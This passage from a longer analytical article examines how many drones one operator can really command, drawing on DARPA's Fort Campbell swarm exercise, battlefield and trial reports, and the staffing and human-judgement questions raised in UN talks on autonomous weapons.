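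No score was low enough to count as underload. This may be partly because the method adds a fixed amount for visual workload, which makes a very low total less likely.

The overload was concentrated in a few shifts. The worst was on 16 November, when DARPA invited visitors to watch and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The team set out 91 real vehicles, 81 of them aircraft, and the commander launched a plan with eight tactics at 10:00. During the first 35 minutes, 74 different vehicles set off, many of them more than once. The score was in the overload range for 16.2% of that time, compared with 4.7% of the rest of the shift.

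Some of that load came from blocked drones. The commander normally gave them time to find their own way out, but when visitors were watching, the commander stepped in early and created tactics to free them and launch more drones.

The highest score of the day, 70, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still blocked and whether the ones flying home had finished their work or been neutralised. The day's longest overload began at 10:43, after most of the visitors had left, and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. The commander was again trying to work out how many vehicles were active, out of action or in need of new batteries. In both cases, the difficulty was in finding out what had happened to the swarm. A commander can launch a plan with 74 vehicles in one press, but still has to find out afterwards why 30 of them have come back.

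### Thirty virtual vehicles and a failing radio

The longest overload of the exercise came the next day, with only 30 virtual vehicles. The team had set out 118 real ones, but the radio network kept failing, and after each network restart the crew had to restart every vehicle. The wind was gusting to 28 miles an hour, so the team first tried a test flight with two drones. At about 12:45 the team switched to virtual vehicles while it worked on the network. The commander created tactics for the virtual vehicles and tried to issue them, but the faults continued. The score stayed above 60 for more than four minutes and averaged 65.

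Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 virtual vehicles at work. The score rose but mostly stayed within the normal range. This is the study's clearest evidence of one person directing over 100 vehicles at once, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated vehicles could not block one another and no one had to change their batteries.

At 13:30, the team tried again with 81 real vehicles and 30 virtual ones. Some of the older drones fell almost immediately, probably because of the wind. The map had stopped updating, so the commander could not see where the vehicles were or order them home when teammates asked. Workload rose again. The commander fixed the problem by changing a communication setting, then began trying to recall all the drones of the model that had been falling.

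The other commander recalled a time when the position data was at least half a minute out of date. The team kept issuing orders although neither the map nor the dispatcher had accurate positions for the vehicles. "We were flying blind," the commander said. Collective command makes this possible because a commander can order a survey of a building without knowing where each drone is. Giving the order still takes little effort, but the commander can't tell whether it is safe or whether any drone is carrying it out.

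### Picking drones and talking to people

Both commanders said choosing vehicles by hand increased their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, because putting together a suitable team for a single survey meant checking drones one by one. When the commanders could not rely on automatic allocation, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for the wider mission. One of them had felt "red lined" in this situation.

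Precise positioning caused similar trouble. To neutralise some markers, the commander had to place a ground robot within about two feet of the marker's estimated position, but the robots' satellite positions could be wrong by up to five metres. The commander also had to guess how the route planner would treat each point, because it might send the robot all the way around the town. Some markers required several robots to be in position at once, and the effort of coordinating robots by hand can grow faster than the number of robots.

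Conversation also added to the load. One commander mentioned a teammate who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. The other said that talking to people outside the headset was a small burden because it meant mentally leaving the mission and then returning to it. An operator who has to brief a superior or answer a radio would face the same interruptions.

In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that workload rose while a commander was preparing a tactic and dropped once it was issued. Launching a mission plan, by contrast, barely changed the workload. One commander said that starting a plan was stressful, since a mistake could have serious consequences, but took little work.

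### Did larger swarms raise workload?

The table lists every shift with workload data. The paper's breakdown of scores by person shows which commander was in charge.

| Commander and shift | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Mean score | Time in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander 1, 11 Nov, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 45.3 | 0.9% |
| Commander 1, 11 Nov, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 51.9 | 9.5% |
| Commander 1, 11 Nov, 18:00 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 44.2 | 0% |
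| Commander 1, 13 Nov | 74 | 20 | 44.4 | 2.2% |
| Commander 1, 14 Nov | up to 93 | up to 118 | 43.1 | 0.5% |
| Commander 1, 17 Nov, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 41.7 | 0% |
| Commander 1, 18 Nov, 13:30 (shared) | 140 | 50 | 42.2 | 0% |
| Commander 2, 11 Nov, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 47.7 | 0% |
| Commander 2, 12 Nov | 55 | 25 | 48.7 | 3.3% |
| Commander 2, 16 Nov | 91 | 30 | 50.5 | 7.7% |
| Commander 2, 17 Nov, 12:00 | up to 118 | up to 125 | 50.3 | 6.1% |
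| Commander 2, 18 Nov, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 48.4 | 2.3% |

These are the numbers of vehicles prepared for each shift, not the numbers working at once. They are also a poor indicator of workload. Commander 1's workload averaged 51.88 with 26 virtual vehicles and 45.25 with 80, on the same day and in the same room. Commander 2 also had 26 virtual vehicles that afternoon and was never overloaded.

In the shifts with real vehicles, the number of vehicles may have had a small effect. Commander 2's average rose from 48.4 with 27 vehicles to 50.5 on the day with 91, and Commander 1's rose from 41.7 with 31 vehicles to 44.4 with 74. The difference between the two commanders was larger, at 6.6 points across the shifts in the town.

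Other conditions changed along with the size of the swarm. Visitors came on the day with 91 vehicles, and commander 2 reported the highest stress of the exercise that day. The shifts with 27 and 31 vehicles came near the end, after both commanders had gained practice and the pressure had eased. During those shifts, the other team's vehicles were also working in the town and appeared on the map. Nobody ran the same mission with different numbers of vehicles, so the study can't separate the effect of swarm size from these differences.

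### How far the "Yes" goes

No single commander deployed 100 real vehicles in any of the measured shifts. On 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, but at least 12 must have been virtual, since the team had only 91 real vehicles ready. On 17 November, the team had 118 real vehicles in place, but only two flew before the team changed the fleet.

The largest shift, with 140 real and 50 virtual vehicles, had two commanders who divided CCAST's part of the town between them. Together they deployed 110 vehicles. Only commander 1 wore the sensors, and that commander's score never reached overload. Commander 1 said that sharing the job lowered the workload. Commander 2, who also launched the mission plans, reported a higher workload because the two had to keep each other informed and work out whose orders had caused what.

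C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones with the Raytheon BBN system. The paper lists no shift with those numbers, and the only listed shift with that many real vehicles is the shared one.

The two commanders were also unusually well prepared. Both had been helping to develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. When the display failed to show a tactic on 17 November, commander 2 fixed the problem during the mission. A soldier with a few days' training might have had to call for help, so the study is weak evidence of how many vehicles an ordinary operator could command.

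In calculating the workload score, the program used the same visual value throughout, whether the commander was waiting for a radio repair or searching the map for missing drones. Yet visual workload seems the component most likely to grow with a swarm, because there are more vehicles and discoveries to look at. Commander 1 considered it the largest part of the job, at 35% of the total. If larger swarms were harder to watch, the score could have left out much of the difference.

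The overall average also includes long stretches in several shifts when the radio was down or the commander was waiting for the next step. Without the four shifts in the hotel, the share of time in overload is still 2.9%. But the 16.2% from the busy opening of 16 November is a better estimate of the load when a commander is trying to keep a large swarm constantly at work.

The printed markers also made the mission easier. Software can read them reliably, so the commander did not have to judge whether a blurred figure was a fighter or a civilian. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that made more recognition errors, or one that displayed a confidence level for each target, might raise the commander's workload.

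Low workload also matters less if the swarm does the job badly or the commander loses track of it. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but they give no measure of success, such as the share of markers found, and did not test what the commanders knew about their vehicles. The Northrop Grumman team's swarm of 100 vehicles detected about 600 markers in 20 minutes, but Taranta and colleagues report no workload measurements from that team. They say their operator had enough awareness of the situation, and leave a proper user study for later.

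### The researchers' replies

Adams and colleagues discuss many of these weaknesses. They say a member of the team had to act as commander because the technology was still under development, the swarm was large, and a mistake could be costly or dangerous. They add that any commander would need training. According to Steinquest, DARPA's next step was to replace "our engineer" with a trained soldier at an Army experiment in early 2022.

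The researchers argue that using a fixed, average value for visual workload was better than leaving vision out, which would have made total workload look too low. They considered an average reasonable because all five components of workload are unlikely to be overloaded at once. This helps justify the general level of the scores, but a fixed value can't show whether visual workload rises with the size of the swarm.

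The program probably overstated how overloaded the commanders were. Stress raised their heart rate and breathing, and the program counted part of that increase as physical effort. At the start of the visitors' shift, it put commander 2's physical workload at 61 out of 100, while the commander rated it near the bottom of the scale. Some of the overload recorded that day may therefore have been nervousness.

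In the Oregon State University interview, Adams says that a commander who stayed overloaded would tire, become more stressed and be less able to run the system safely, but that the high workload scores never lasted more than a few minutes. When she asked the commanders whether they had ever felt unable to continue, they said no, which doesn't rule out having felt "red lined" at times. Still, a few minutes can matter when drones are falling out of the sky. The experimenter also missed a scheduled workload rating during one of the peaks on 17 November because of a distraction.

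She presents the result as a first step towards the evidence that regulators would need, not as "a final solution". She attributes it to the drones' ability to recover from many problems on their own and to tactics that let one order direct many vehicles. The shifts support that explanation, since workload was highest when recovery or automatic allocation failed.

Even with these reservations, the commander ran far more vehicles than one person could control separately. In earlier experiments, people could direct at most 8 to 12 robots individually. In the first 35 minutes of 16 November, 74 real vehicles took off, about six times the top of that range. Had the commander handled them one at a time, each would have received about 28 seconds of attention in total, including route planning and any repeat launches. The commander was overloaded for about a sixth of that period but kept the mission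 going. The team did not keep adding vehicles until the mission suffered, so it is unknown how many more the same person could have managed.

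## What do armed forces count when they say "one operator"?

At Fort Campbell, one operator entered the orders for 174 vehicles, but a team of about a dozen ran the swarm, or roughly 14 vehicles per person. Claims from 2025 and 2026 are similarly ambiguous. "One operator, many drones" can refer to the drones a crew launched, the drones in the air at once, or the number the software could handle in theory. The operator may have chosen a target for the whole group or flown each drone by hand.

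### Flying the last minutes by hand

In the cargo system that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in November 2026, the drones take off one after another and navigate without GPS, but the operator flies each one by hand in the final minutes. One person can steer only one drone at a time, so the drones must complete this stage one by one.

Suppose the hand-flown part takes three minutes, and the operator needs another 30 seconds to switch to the drone and work out where it is. If ten drones take off a minute apart and fly at the same speed, they arrive a minute apart, but the operator can take only one every three and a half minutes. The second drone waits two and a half minutes, and the tenth hovers near the front for more than 22 minutes, fully loaded and draining its battery. The crew can avoid this queue by launching a drone every three and a half minutes, but then the tenth leaves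 about half an hour after the first.

The spacing also determines how many drones the operator can claim to control. If each trip takes 35 minutes and software flies the drones home, ten are in the air at once. This follows the fan-out formula, with the automatic part of the flight as neglect time. If the destination is farther away and each trip takes 70 minutes, twenty are in the air, but the operator still completes only 17 deliveries an hour. Cutting the hand-flown part to one minute would raise that figure to 40, while adding drones would not raise it.

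Spaced arrivals matter little when drones carry supplies, but more in an attack meant to overwhelm a defence. Tollast argues in a RUSI commentary that dozens of drones attacking at once could use up much of a defender's stock of interceptors. If one pilot steers each drone to its target in turn, the drones arrive minutes apart and the defenders can deal with them one by one. The pilots of Lasar's Group, with up to five bombers each, face the same constraint.

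### Swarm software in combat

With software from the company Swarmer, the operator doesn't fly the drones by hand. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes how the software works, drawing on The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025). The operator sets a zone to search and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. The drones then decide which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery level and remaining bombs. The operator can call off the mission.

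The number of drones reported depends on whether one counts what the software was designed for, what has been tested, or what crews usually fly. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones and had tested it with 25, but crews typically flew three, one for reconnaissance and two to drop bombs. The design figure was therefore 230 times the usual number. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, adds that some units had launched eight at once and that Swarmer was preparing a test with 100.

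The operator also had a planner and a navigator. Cherevko reports that these three people did work that would otherwise have taken nine. With three drones, that is one person per drone instead of three. This is a real saving, but "one operator, three drones" leaves out the planner and the navigator. If the same crew could manage eight drones, there would be almost three drones per person, and with 25 drones there would be about eight.

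The radio link also limits the operator, who can transmit to the swarm only once a minute to avoid enemy interference. Sending a separate order to each of 100 drones would take 100 minutes, longer than many small drones can fly. With that many drones, the operator would have to rely almost entirely on collective commands and on the software to handle exceptions.

It is harder to establish how widely Ukrainian units use such swarms. One officer told the *Journal* that his unit had used the software more than 100 times. A year later, *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), a commentary for the think tank CEPA, put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink and Westlake write as developers of the software, and they count missions it "supported", which could include flights with a single drone. If most of those missions involved only a few drones, Tollast could also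 be right that swarms have not been used on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

### Trials with three to ten drones

Recent trials have mostly used so few drones that one person might also manage them by controlling each one separately. In a 2025 trial on Salisbury Plain, a British Army training area, one operator controlled three air and ground drones from a crewed command vehicle, Forces News reports. The operator needed someone else to drive the command vehicle, or had to stop controlling the drones to drive it.

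In an earlier British Army trial, two systems had similar ratios of drones to operators but gave the operator different jobs. With one, the operator used a tablet to task each of four drones by hand. With the other, the operator assigned missions to six drones, which carried them out autonomously. Each extra drone would need its own instructions in the first system but perhaps not in the second, although a trial with only six drones can't show how many could be added this way.

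In January 2026, the Pentagon ran an experiment called Swarm Forge in which one drone led three expendable attack drones. They hit three simulated tanks within seconds of one another. Auterion, which made the software, said one operator chose the targets and left the details to the drones (Breaking Defense, *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, 2026). At the timings in the cargo example, if one person had flown each final approach by hand, the third strike would have come seven minutes after the first. The experiment is modest evidence of how many drones one operator can command, but it shows that one operator's drones can arrive almost together, which one person flying them by hand could not achieve.

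Sweden's demonstration was larger. A video from January 2025 shows ten quadcopters taking off together and sending pictures to operators on the ground. A spokesperson for Saab, which helped write the control software, said a single operator could assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). This is the company's description of what the software allows, and the video is not evidence that one person can run several swarms through a whole mission.

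| System | Setting | Drones | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo system | Front line, 2026 | Number not published | Marks an area, then flies each drone by hand at the end |
| Swarmer | Combat, 2025 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Sets the search zone and orders strikes |
| Salisbury Plain | Trial, 2025 | 3, in the air and on the ground | Controls them from a crewed vehicle |
| Swarm Forge | Trial, 2026 | 4 | Chooses the targets |
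| Saab's software | Demonstration, 2025 | 10 | Assigns tasks to the swarm |

In other trials, operators worked in teams. During the Army Warfighting Experiment in June 2026, Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drones to look for targets in woodland. The software divided the search area among the drones, but the operator whom the Australian Department of Defence (2026) interviewed was second-in-command of a section and worked with a team. In a trial that the Royal Navy (2026) reported in August, aircrew in a modified Wildcat helicopter, drone operators and technical experts together ran drones alongside crewed aircraft and ships. Both trials tested whether uncrewed systems can work together and with existing forces, so readers would learn little about either trial from the number of drones per operator.

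### Announcements and forecasts

Companies often advertise one-person control before anyone has published how many drones that means. In June 2026, Thales began flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system intended to let drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The same month, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*, the Israeli drone maker Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one operator controlling multiple aircraft, but "multiple" could mean two or twenty.

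The Pentagon's prize programme, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is at a similar stage. Newsroom America's account of the November 2026 announcement describes a single operator directing "a mixed fleet" but does not give its size. The competition was meant to take about six months but was still running in November. Breaking Defense quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies, including one for vehicles one to five to take up a formation. A system can carry out that order with only five vehicles, far fewer than the hundreds of drones that swarm designers have in mind.

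The guidance does require the software to show operators realistically which vehicles they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control", which a simple count of drones doesn't show. If an operator launched 100 drones and jamming cut off 40 of them, the reported ratio would still be 100 drones per operator, but only 60 could receive a new order. The other 40 would still be carrying out earlier instructions.

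Manufacturers' forecasts go much higher. Janes reports that L3Harris, an American defence company, expects its AMORPHOUS software to let one operator control thousands of systems. razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq* describes Swarmer's software as allowing control of "dozens or hundreds" of drones, compared with the three that crews typically used in 2025. These figures describe how many drones the software might coordinate, but don't include the people who would have to prepare, launch and watch over them.

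Light shows produce high ratios too. The Melbourne show had about 71 drones per person, counting both pilots and the five ground crew that the operator's manual required, but every drone followed a fixed route. RUSI's commentary warns that people sometimes base their visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan on such shows. A large formation is therefore weak evidence of how many drones a Chinese soldier could command in a changing mission.

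### Counting everyone's work

Operators are a small part of the drone workforce. Tollast estimates that trained tactical drone operators make up under 0.5% of the British Army, while people often put Ukraine's drone forces at under 5% of its military. He considers these percentages misleading because drivers, radio specialists, engineers, electronic-warfare specialists and people who assemble bombs support each operator. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* notes that most unmanned systems in use need crews of several people.

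Much of this work grows with the number of drones, even if the operator's does not. Gosselin-Malo gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for the small drones typical of swarms, so keeping ten in the air takes 20 battery changes an hour, and keeping 100 up takes 200. If it takes two minutes to collect a drone, change its battery and check it, 100 drones create almost seven hours of work every hour, which would occupy seven people while one operator commanded the swarm.

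Loading weapons adds more work. Swarmer's bombers can carry up to 25 small bombs each, so somebody may have to fit 50 before a typical flight with two bombers. At a minute per bomb, that takes 50 minutes. Fully loading a swarm with 24 bombers would take ten hours, however few orders the operator gave.

A fairer measure than drones per operator would include everyone's time before, during and after the mission:

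work per flight hour = total hours of work / (number of drones × hours each drone flies)

The figures in this example are invented to show how the measure works. One crew flies five drones for half an hour, controlling each separately. A larger crew flies 30 drones for the same time, commanding them as a group. In both cases, launching, recovering and recharging take 12 minutes per drone, and one safety spotter can watch ten drones. The smaller fleet's operator studies its video during the flight. The larger fleet produces too much video for one person to study, so analysts spend ten minutes on the video from each drone.

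| Hours of work | 5 drones | 30 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 4 |
| Commanding the drones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Launch, batteries and recovery | 1 | 6 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Video analysis | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 17 |
| Work per flight hour | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The number of drones per operator rises from 5 to 30, but each flight hour takes slightly more total work than before. Planners and analysts have taken on the extra planning and the video work, so the operator does no more than with the smaller fleet.

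The result could easily go the other way. If the crew reuses the plan for ten missions, planning falls to 0.4 hours per mission and work per flight hour falls to 0.9. If software on the drones also replaces the analysts, work per flight hour falls to about 0.6, most of it launching, recovering and recharging. Tollast mentions an American demonstration of a ground vehicle that can launch 20 drones, which would save some of that time, though somebody still has to load the vehicle. One-way attack drones need no recovery or new batteries, so they suit a large swarm better than drones that return.

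An armed force that wanted to compare systems would need to publish more than one ratio. It could state how many drones it launched, how many flew at once and how many the operator could still reach. It would also have to say whether the operator took over individual drones, and count the hours everyone else worked. Those hours might make a trial with visiting engineers look worse than an established unit, because engineers on a prototype do work that later versions may not need, so it would help to list development staff separately from the field crew.

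### Work that moves to other people

Collective command can shift work to before the flight as well as to another person. For the 2026 Army Warfighting Experiment, soldiers had to load many pictures of battlefield objects so that the software could recognise targets. In the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, a drone pilot from the Irish Guards calls this "a mammoth task". Counting only the people at the controls during the flight leaves out this work, which is never quite finished because an enemy can change its vehicles or camouflage.

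Intelligence work also shifts to before launch. A pilot who steers by camera can see that a truck has left and look for it nearby, but if a drone may lose contact, somebody has to confirm the truck's location beforehand. Fink and Westlake write that people must check information, locate it accurately, update it and judge its reliability before launch, because there may be little chance to correct it later. They give the example of Molfar Intelligence, a partner that gathers and cross-checks satellite observations, images and battlefield reports. The drones depend on this work, though Molfar's analysts may never touch the controls. Swarmer can also use the verified data to improve how its software recognises objects.

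Moving work away from pilots can be worthwhile even if it saves no labour overall. An analyst can work far from the front, and a planner can take an hour over a decision that a pilot would have to make in seconds. Tollast expects software of this kind to let people send out groups of drones with minimal training, and the Pentagon wants its orchestrator to work for service members who are not specialist pilots. If a force is short of trained pilots, replacing an hour of a pilot's time with two hours of battery changes could still put more drones in the air.

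The benefit depends on the other people being available when they are needed. Battery crews have to work near the launch site, where an enemy may find them, and intelligence about a moving target can go out of date within minutes. If two analysts each take ten minutes to confirm a target, they need two and a half hours to confirm 30. By then the first target may have moved, even though the operator was ready to launch all 30 drones with one command.

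## How much human judgement is left for each strike?

An operator who sends 30 drones at 30 targets with one command has two jobs. The first is to run the mission by getting the drones to the right area and changing the plan if it fails. The second is to judge each strike by considering whether the target is what the software reports, who is nearby, and whether the attack should go ahead.

Most evidence on large swarms concerns the first job. At Fort Campbell, the targets were printed markers, so the commanders had little to judge. In a real attack, judgement takes time because the laws of war (international humanitarian law) require the attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions.

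### Seconds per drone and per attack

An operator who does no other work and divides an hour equally among 100 drones can give each one 36 seconds of attention, or 12 seconds with 300 drones. If each of the 100 drones raises one exception an hour that takes 30 seconds to handle, the operator has six seconds per drone left for everything else.

Those averages can mislead, because many drones in a swarm may never attack anything. If a person has to assess every attack, the load depends on how often attacks happen:

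people needed = attacks per minute × minutes per assessment

If a swarm carries out 20 attacks in 10 minutes and a person needs one minute to assess each, the assessments take the full attention of two people, whether the swarm has 40 drones or 400. The one-minute figure is invented, and the number of people needed changes in proportion to it.

| Time per assessment | Total work | Full-time attention | People needed if each is busy at most 70% of the time |
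|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 minutes | Half a person | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 person | 2 |
| 1 minute | 20 minutes | 2 people | 3 |
| 3 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 people | 9 |

If one person reviews every target and spends a minute on each, a queue forms when the swarm finds a new target every 30 seconds. The person gets to the twentieth target nine and a half minutes after the swarm finds it. By then, a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour has gone almost five kilometres.

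If assessing a target takes one minute, a swarm of 200 drones that mostly watches but attacks twice an hour needs two minutes of human judgement an hour. But armed forces often want large swarms so that they can attack more. If 300 one-way attack drones each hit a different target within an hour, assessing the targets takes five people's full attention for that hour. Drones sent at the same target can share one assessment, so 60 drones attacking in threes need 20 assessments.

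### Approving without judging

One person can keep up with 20 attacks in 10 minutes by spending 30 seconds on each instead of a minute. A log would still show that a human had approved every strike. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of disarmament think tanks, Verbruggen (2019) warns that people who make the final decision to strike may still not be meaningfully engaged. They may lose track of the situation or accept a machine's recommendation without examining it.

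Having to step in suddenly makes this worse. Barca suggests that an operator can take over a swarm's decisions during high-risk tasks, but Verbruggen warns that someone who steps in after supervising may rush the decision. A Ukrainian pilot who flies the last minutes by hand has been watching the approach, whereas a swarm operator may first see the target when the approval request appears.

Diplomats have also considered approvals that are only a formality. A 2024 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". The campaign group Article 36 supported that wording in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) because it closed a loophole. Under it, a swarm that counts as autonomous with one overloaded operator could count as human-controlled if it had three operators with time to think.

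That sentence was missing from the December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the group of government experts that ran the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Under the newer draft, states should instead take measures against automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily), train operators, and give them displays they can understand. These measures could improve a 30-second decision, but they don't give the operator more time.

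### Judging the attack as a whole

On one view, nobody needs to assess each strike. The commander chooses the type of target, the area, the time and the limits on force, and that decision covers everything the swarm then does. An artillery commander who orders a barrage doesn't approve each shell, and a battalion commander doesn't approve each soldier's shot. If that single decision is enough, a larger swarm doesn't have to take more of the commander's attention.

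There is also an engineering argument for this view. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) argued that as a swarm grows, human control has to shift to the swarm as a whole. That is a good reason to steer a swarm collectively, but it doesn't show that one decision is enough to judge all of its attacks.

The December 2025 draft contains a version of this approach. It lists limits on target types, duration, area and "the number of engagements" a system can undertake autonomously among the ways to control a weapon's effects. A system still counts as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets, so these limits are conditions for using an autonomous weapon and don't change its classification.

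The limit on engagements affects an operator's workload most. Suppose a swarm may attack five targets before it needs a new order, and it makes 20 attacks in 10 minutes. Assessing each target separately for one minute would take the operator 20 minutes. Giving four orders, at two minutes each, takes eight minutes, but only because the operator spends less time examining each target. If the operator examines all five targets for a minute each before every order, the total is 20 minutes again.

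Several governments want to keep this flexibility. According to an automatic UN transcript from September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons required systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" could mean one decision for a whole swarm or one for each target, so the phrase doesn't specify how many drones a person may command.

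Who sets the limits also matters. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems. For each new mission, commanders using Aegis, a naval system, write rules for how it may act. Operators of the Patriot missile system choose among ready-made modes on a display, so their choices reflect more of the designers' thinking. She makes the same criticism of ready-made swarm tactics. An operator who picks "attack vehicles in this area" from a menu may be relying on a programmer's idea of a vehicle. Writing rules for each mission would make the commander's judgement more specific, and most of that work could happen before launch.

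### Shells, soldiers and swarms

Like a swarm, an artillery shell doesn't exercise judgement, and armies can still use shells lawfully. But a shell lands soon after firing, near a point that somebody chose, whereas a swarm can search for half an hour and attack wherever it finds something that matches its target description.

Suppose a barrage covers a square 200 metres on each side for one minute, and a swarm searches a square two kilometres on each side for 30 minutes. The swarm covers 100 times the area for 30 times as long, so if civilians are equally likely to arrive at any place and moment, there are 3,000 times as many chances for someone to enter the attack area after the commander's decision. The danger need not be 3,000 times as great, because the drones may strike only a few points in that area, but the commander's information is much more likely to be out of date.

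Verbruggen concludes that governments should not judge swarms by the standards for munitions. Far more can happen after a swarm is launched, and its drones also respond to one another, so she thinks some control after launch is necessary.

Comparing the swarm to a subordinate unit deals with part of this problem, because soldiers also move around and respond to events. Their commander can give a broad order because each soldier can recognise when the situation has changed. A soldier who sees a fighter surrender can hold fire, and a squad leader can call off an attack when a family comes out of the building. When a commander sends 100 soldiers, up to 101 people can judge what is happening, whereas a commander who sends 100 drones may be the only person who can.

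The law also treats soldiers and drones differently. According to the GGE on LAWS draft, the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A soldier who commits an unlawful attack can be held responsible alongside the commander, but responsibility for a swarm stays with the people who designed, approved and used it.

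One reasonable counterargument is that a well-tested drone might misidentify fewer targets than a soldier under fire, since soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. Commanders also already rely on training they did not conduct. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, according to another automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. Neither point shows how accurately a particular swarm would recognise a surrender or a civilian car. Even a drone that identifies objects better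 than a person may not be able to judge whether the expected harm is worth the military gain.

The comparison with a unit therefore supports giving a swarm a task, but it is a weaker argument for giving the swarm as much freedom as soldiers. A commander can compensate for the lack of soldiers' judgement by setting narrower limits, but this takes time. If the two-kilometre square is divided into 500-metre squares, there are 16 areas to assign. If each order also lasts 10 minutes instead of 30, covering the whole square for half an hour takes 48 orders, even with the same number of drones. At one minute per order, the commander has 48 minutes of work to do in 30 minutes.

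### Understanding and affecting each attack

The opposing view is that a person must understand each attack and be able to change or stop it. General limits are not enough on this view because, as the ICRC warns, users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". If human judgement means judging each target in its surroundings, a swarm exceeds its operator's capacity when it attacks faster than the operator can assess targets.

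According to Verbruggen, legal advisers normally check an attack before launch, and the operator of a drone or aircraft then checks whether the situation has changed before the final engagement. She expects swarm operators to find this second check harder, because swarms tend to have simple sensors, limited bandwidth and delayed signals. Her view of the technology is dated, since she thought military swarms were still a few decades away but Ukrainian units were using small ones within six years. Better sensors would let an operator see each target more clearly, but examining 20 targets would still take time.

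An operator who approves a target may still not understand the attack. Verbruggen notes that drones can have some freedom in carrying out an attack even when humans choose the targets. An operator might approve a strike on a truck without knowing that the drones will approach over a school. To understand the attack, the operator would also have to consider the route, the timing and the number of drones, which could make each assessment take well over a minute.

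The operator also needs time to intervene. The Ukrainian operators who can transmit only once a minute might notice a civilian but be too late to stop the strike, because a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre between transmissions.

The ICRC's own proposals fall between the two positions. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the rest, including the scale of their use. They would not ban all autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asks states to restrict the targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. These remain military objects, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon.

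Such a restriction could keep a commander's advance judgement valid for longer. Someone who has authorised attacks on tanks doesn't have to keep checking whether each tank has become civilian property, although the presence of people nearby can still change the decision. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would remove some of the hardest judgements, such as whether a fighter is wounded or surrendering. With these limits, one person could responsibly oversee more attacks, but a person would have to choose the target in many of the attacks that small drones now make on soldiers.

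Human Rights Watch wants an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), it objected that the December draft had dropped a requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. The ICRC's August paper describes a later draft that again included such requirements. An explanation helps an operator before a strike only if there is time to read it. Afterwards, it can help establish who was responsible and perhaps improve the next mission.

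Verbruggen raises a problem of fairness that applies to both positions. She thinks people must remain fully accountable for what a weapon does, but doubts that it is fair to place that burden on an operator who is struggling to control it. An operator who approved 20 attacks at 30 seconds each could be held responsible for all of them, even though the commander limited the time by assigning only one person to the job. A second assessor would double the time available for each decision.

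Little research shows how much time a sound decision needs. In a brief, UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, described research on how people can be effectively and responsibly involved in swarms as nascent. In *Swarm Robotics*, the institute's longer study, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) recommend that diplomats use swarms and their command models to work out how control may or may not operate in military practice. An experiment could do part of this by showing trained operators a mixture of lawful and unlawful targets at one, two and four a minute, and counting how many unlawful targets they approved. The number of targets per minute at which errors began to rise would be a better basis for staffing than an assumed minute per strike.

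### The UN talks in late 2026

The government experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair told the September meeting that the report included a requirement for control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The December draft therefore shows which limits the experts were considering, but it is not a reliable guide to the wording they agreed.

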